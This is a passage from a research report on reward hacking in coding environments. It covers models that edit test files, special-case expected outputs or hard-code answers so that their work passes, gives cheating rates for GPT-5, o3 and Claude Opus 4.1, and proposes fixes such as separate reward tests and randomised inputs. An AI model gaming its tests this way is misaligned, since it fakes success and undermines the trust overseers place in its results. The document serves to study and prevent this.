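- Making the files read-only restored that success and prevented edits. It helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which had mainly cheated by editing, and it left special-casing and altered comparisons possible.

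The models still passed a few impossible tasks without seeing the tests. The researchers think most of these programs were written to fit several readings of the task, so these passes may not be deliberate cheating.

A failure message after each submission had a smaller effect than access to the files. Averaged over the models, allowing several submissions with feedback raised success on the ordinary tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. Other changes reduced cheating without hiding anything. When the models could end the episode by flagging the task for human attention, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while success on ordinary tasks dropped slightly. Claude Opus 4.1's cheating rate fell much less. On the LiveCodeBench problems, instructing GPT-5 to stop at a faulty test, instead of just to pass all the tests,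 reduced its cheating rate from 92% to 1%.

Contradictory tests are rare in a well-kept environment, so these rates do not show how often a model cheats on ordinary tasks. The models also date from 2025 and had finished training before the experiment. But a milder version of the problem is common. OpenAI's audit of difficult SWE-bench Verified tasks found many tests that reject correct solutions. A policy training on such tasks earns a reward only by producing the behavior the test checks for, and a detailed failure message reveals what that is.

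### Feedback from one set of tests, reward from another

A designer can give detailed failure messages without rewarding special cases by using separate tests for feedback and reward, as RLEF does. In the median task, a policy that copies the expected output, 2, from a message about `[3, 1, 2]` gets no reward if the reward depends on `[9, 7, 8]`.

A short calculation shows how much this changes the incentive. After a failure, let r be the probability that an honest attempt produces a correct program, and let f be the probability that a wrong program passes the reward tests. An honest attempt earns the reward with probability

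r + (1 − r)f

because a failed repair can still slip through. A special-casing program is wrong, so if it passes as often as other wrong programs, it earns the reward with probability f. The honest attempt is ahead by

r + (1 − r)f − f = r(1 − f)

With r = 0.3 and f = 0.02, honest repair earns the reward 31% of the time and special-casing earns it 2% of the time. If the visible tests determined the reward, special-casing would earn it every time. If the reward tests are separate but as weak as the public tests in Jha's experiments, where f was 0.43, the figures are 60% and 43%. The smaller gap gives training a weaker signal in favor of honest repair, so the reward tests need to be strong as well as separate from the visible tests.

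The reward tests also have to check the same requirements as the visible tests or the task description. If only the reward tests require `None` for an empty list, the policy never gets a message about that requirement, and an otherwise good program gets no reward.

Repository tasks seldom have enough tests to split into two sets. The median task in SWE-bench Verified has one fail-to-pass test, so a designer who wants a second set must write it or have a model write it. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that 61.9% of the tests a model wrote to strengthen weak suites fail on the reference solution. The designer can run every new test on that solution and discard the failures, but a test that passes may still accept wrong patches, so the audit counts a new test only if it also fails on the wrong patch it is meant to block.

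Other environments use the same tests for feedback and reward, and keep different tasks for evaluation. FC-SWE trains on ten repositories that do not appear in SWE-bench Verified, and its retry prompts include output from the tests that determine the reward. Evaluating on different repositories shows whether the skill carries over to them. Training can still reward a patch that special-cases a failed test, because each retry starts from a clean repository but the prompt contains the failure.

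### Changing the inputs and limiting the runs

An environment can also make copied answers useless by changing the inputs. For the median, it could draw new random lists for each run and compare the program's output with that of a correct reference. A special case for `[3, 1, 2]` would almost never apply again, so the message could safely contain the expected value. The policy could still fit the way the environment generates lists. If every list has an odd length, for example, the sorting program always passes.

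This works for functions with a reference solution and inputs that are easy to generate. It is harder in a repository, where a test may set up a database or a web page for one particular bug. The developers' fix can still serve as the reference if the test can run with different values. For the Django page that displays JSON, the environment could vary the value in the field and compare the resulting page with the one the fixed code produces. The generated values would have to include some that JSON cannot represent, or the faulty patch from Ahmed and colleagues' experiment would pass.

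Limiting the number of test runs restricts how many expected answers a policy can collect, but only if each message is short. If a suite has 100 tests and each message contains one failure, five runs reveal at most five expected answers, and the policy has to pass the other tests with code that works. If the message contains every failure, the policy can copy all the answers after one run. Liang and colleagues' message with a single random failure did as well as the complete logs on the tasks where they can be compared, which suggests that short messages need not greatly reduce the number of successful repairs.

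The autoresearch experiment suggests roughly when copying starts. After 13 experiments in the first study, Codex's scores were between 0.026 and 0.044, not far ahead of Claude's final scores of 0.062 to 0.088. Codex gained the rest of its lead in later experiments, largely by hard-coding answers. A limit of 13 experiments would probably have prevented much of this hard-coding. In the second study, the Codex run with eight experiments was about as accurate on held-out verses as the runs with 20 and 22.

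Limiting feedback can hurt performance more on harder tasks. With test output after each failure, the model trained with *FC-SWE* solved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified within two attempts and 70.7% within 11. The official tests supplied both the output and the score, so an unknown part of that gain may come from patches that only fit the tests.

### Reducing the detail during training

A designer could also start with detailed messages and shorten them as the policy improves. Early in training, when almost every attempt fails, seeing a test's expected value can help the policy reach the first successes that training needs. Later, shorter messages would leave less to copy and give the policy a reason to get its first program right.

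The closest published method removes the messages all at once. In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) first let a model make up to 20 attempts at each training problem, with a memory of its last answer and the feedback on it in the prompt. They then train the model, given only the task, to match the predictions it makes when it can also see a memory that led to a correct answer. During the attempts, adding feedback to a prompt that contained a previous wrong answer reduced how often the models repeated that answer from 62.8% to 35.9%.

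On LiveCodeBench problems that the models had not trained on, the method raised Qwen3-8B's score from 19.8% to 25.5%, while ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO raised it to 26.0%. The method raised Olmo-3-7B's score from 21.3% to 24.1%, while GRPO did not improve it. The models therefore kept some of their gains from feedback after it was removed, but the method did not consistently beat training without feedback on code.

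Removing failure messages from training can also weaken the policy's ability to use them. In one version of *FC-SWE*, the model retried after a failure during training without seeing its failed patch or the test output. The table compares the policies on SWE-bench Verified, where they all received both after a failed first attempt.

| Training | Solved at the first attempt (%) | Solved within two attempts (%) | First failures repaired by the second attempt (%) |
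|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempts (GRPO) | 38.9 | 48.5 | 15.7 |
| Retries without failure messages | 40.4 | 47.9 | 12.6 |
| Retries with failure messages | 41.7 | 52.8 | 19.0 |

Training with failure messages improved the second attempt by 6.4 points over training with blind retries, and the first attempt by 1.3 points. The policy trained on blind retries was worse at using a message than the one that had never trained on retries. Each policy was trained only once, so some of these differences might not recur in another run. Even so, removing the messages entirely seems like a mistake if the deployed model will read full test output.

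FC-SWE compares training with and without the messages. Hübotter and colleagues also varied the feedback during training, but they gave it to a teacher copy of the model instead of putting it in the policy's own prompt. Tao and colleagues changed only which tests produced the feedback. As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to compare the results of training the same model at several levels of detail, or with detail that shrinks step by step, although one may exist under another description. Such an experiment would need three sets of tests, one for the messages, one for the reward and one kept out of training, because only the last can show whether the policy learned to repair programs or to satisfy the other two.
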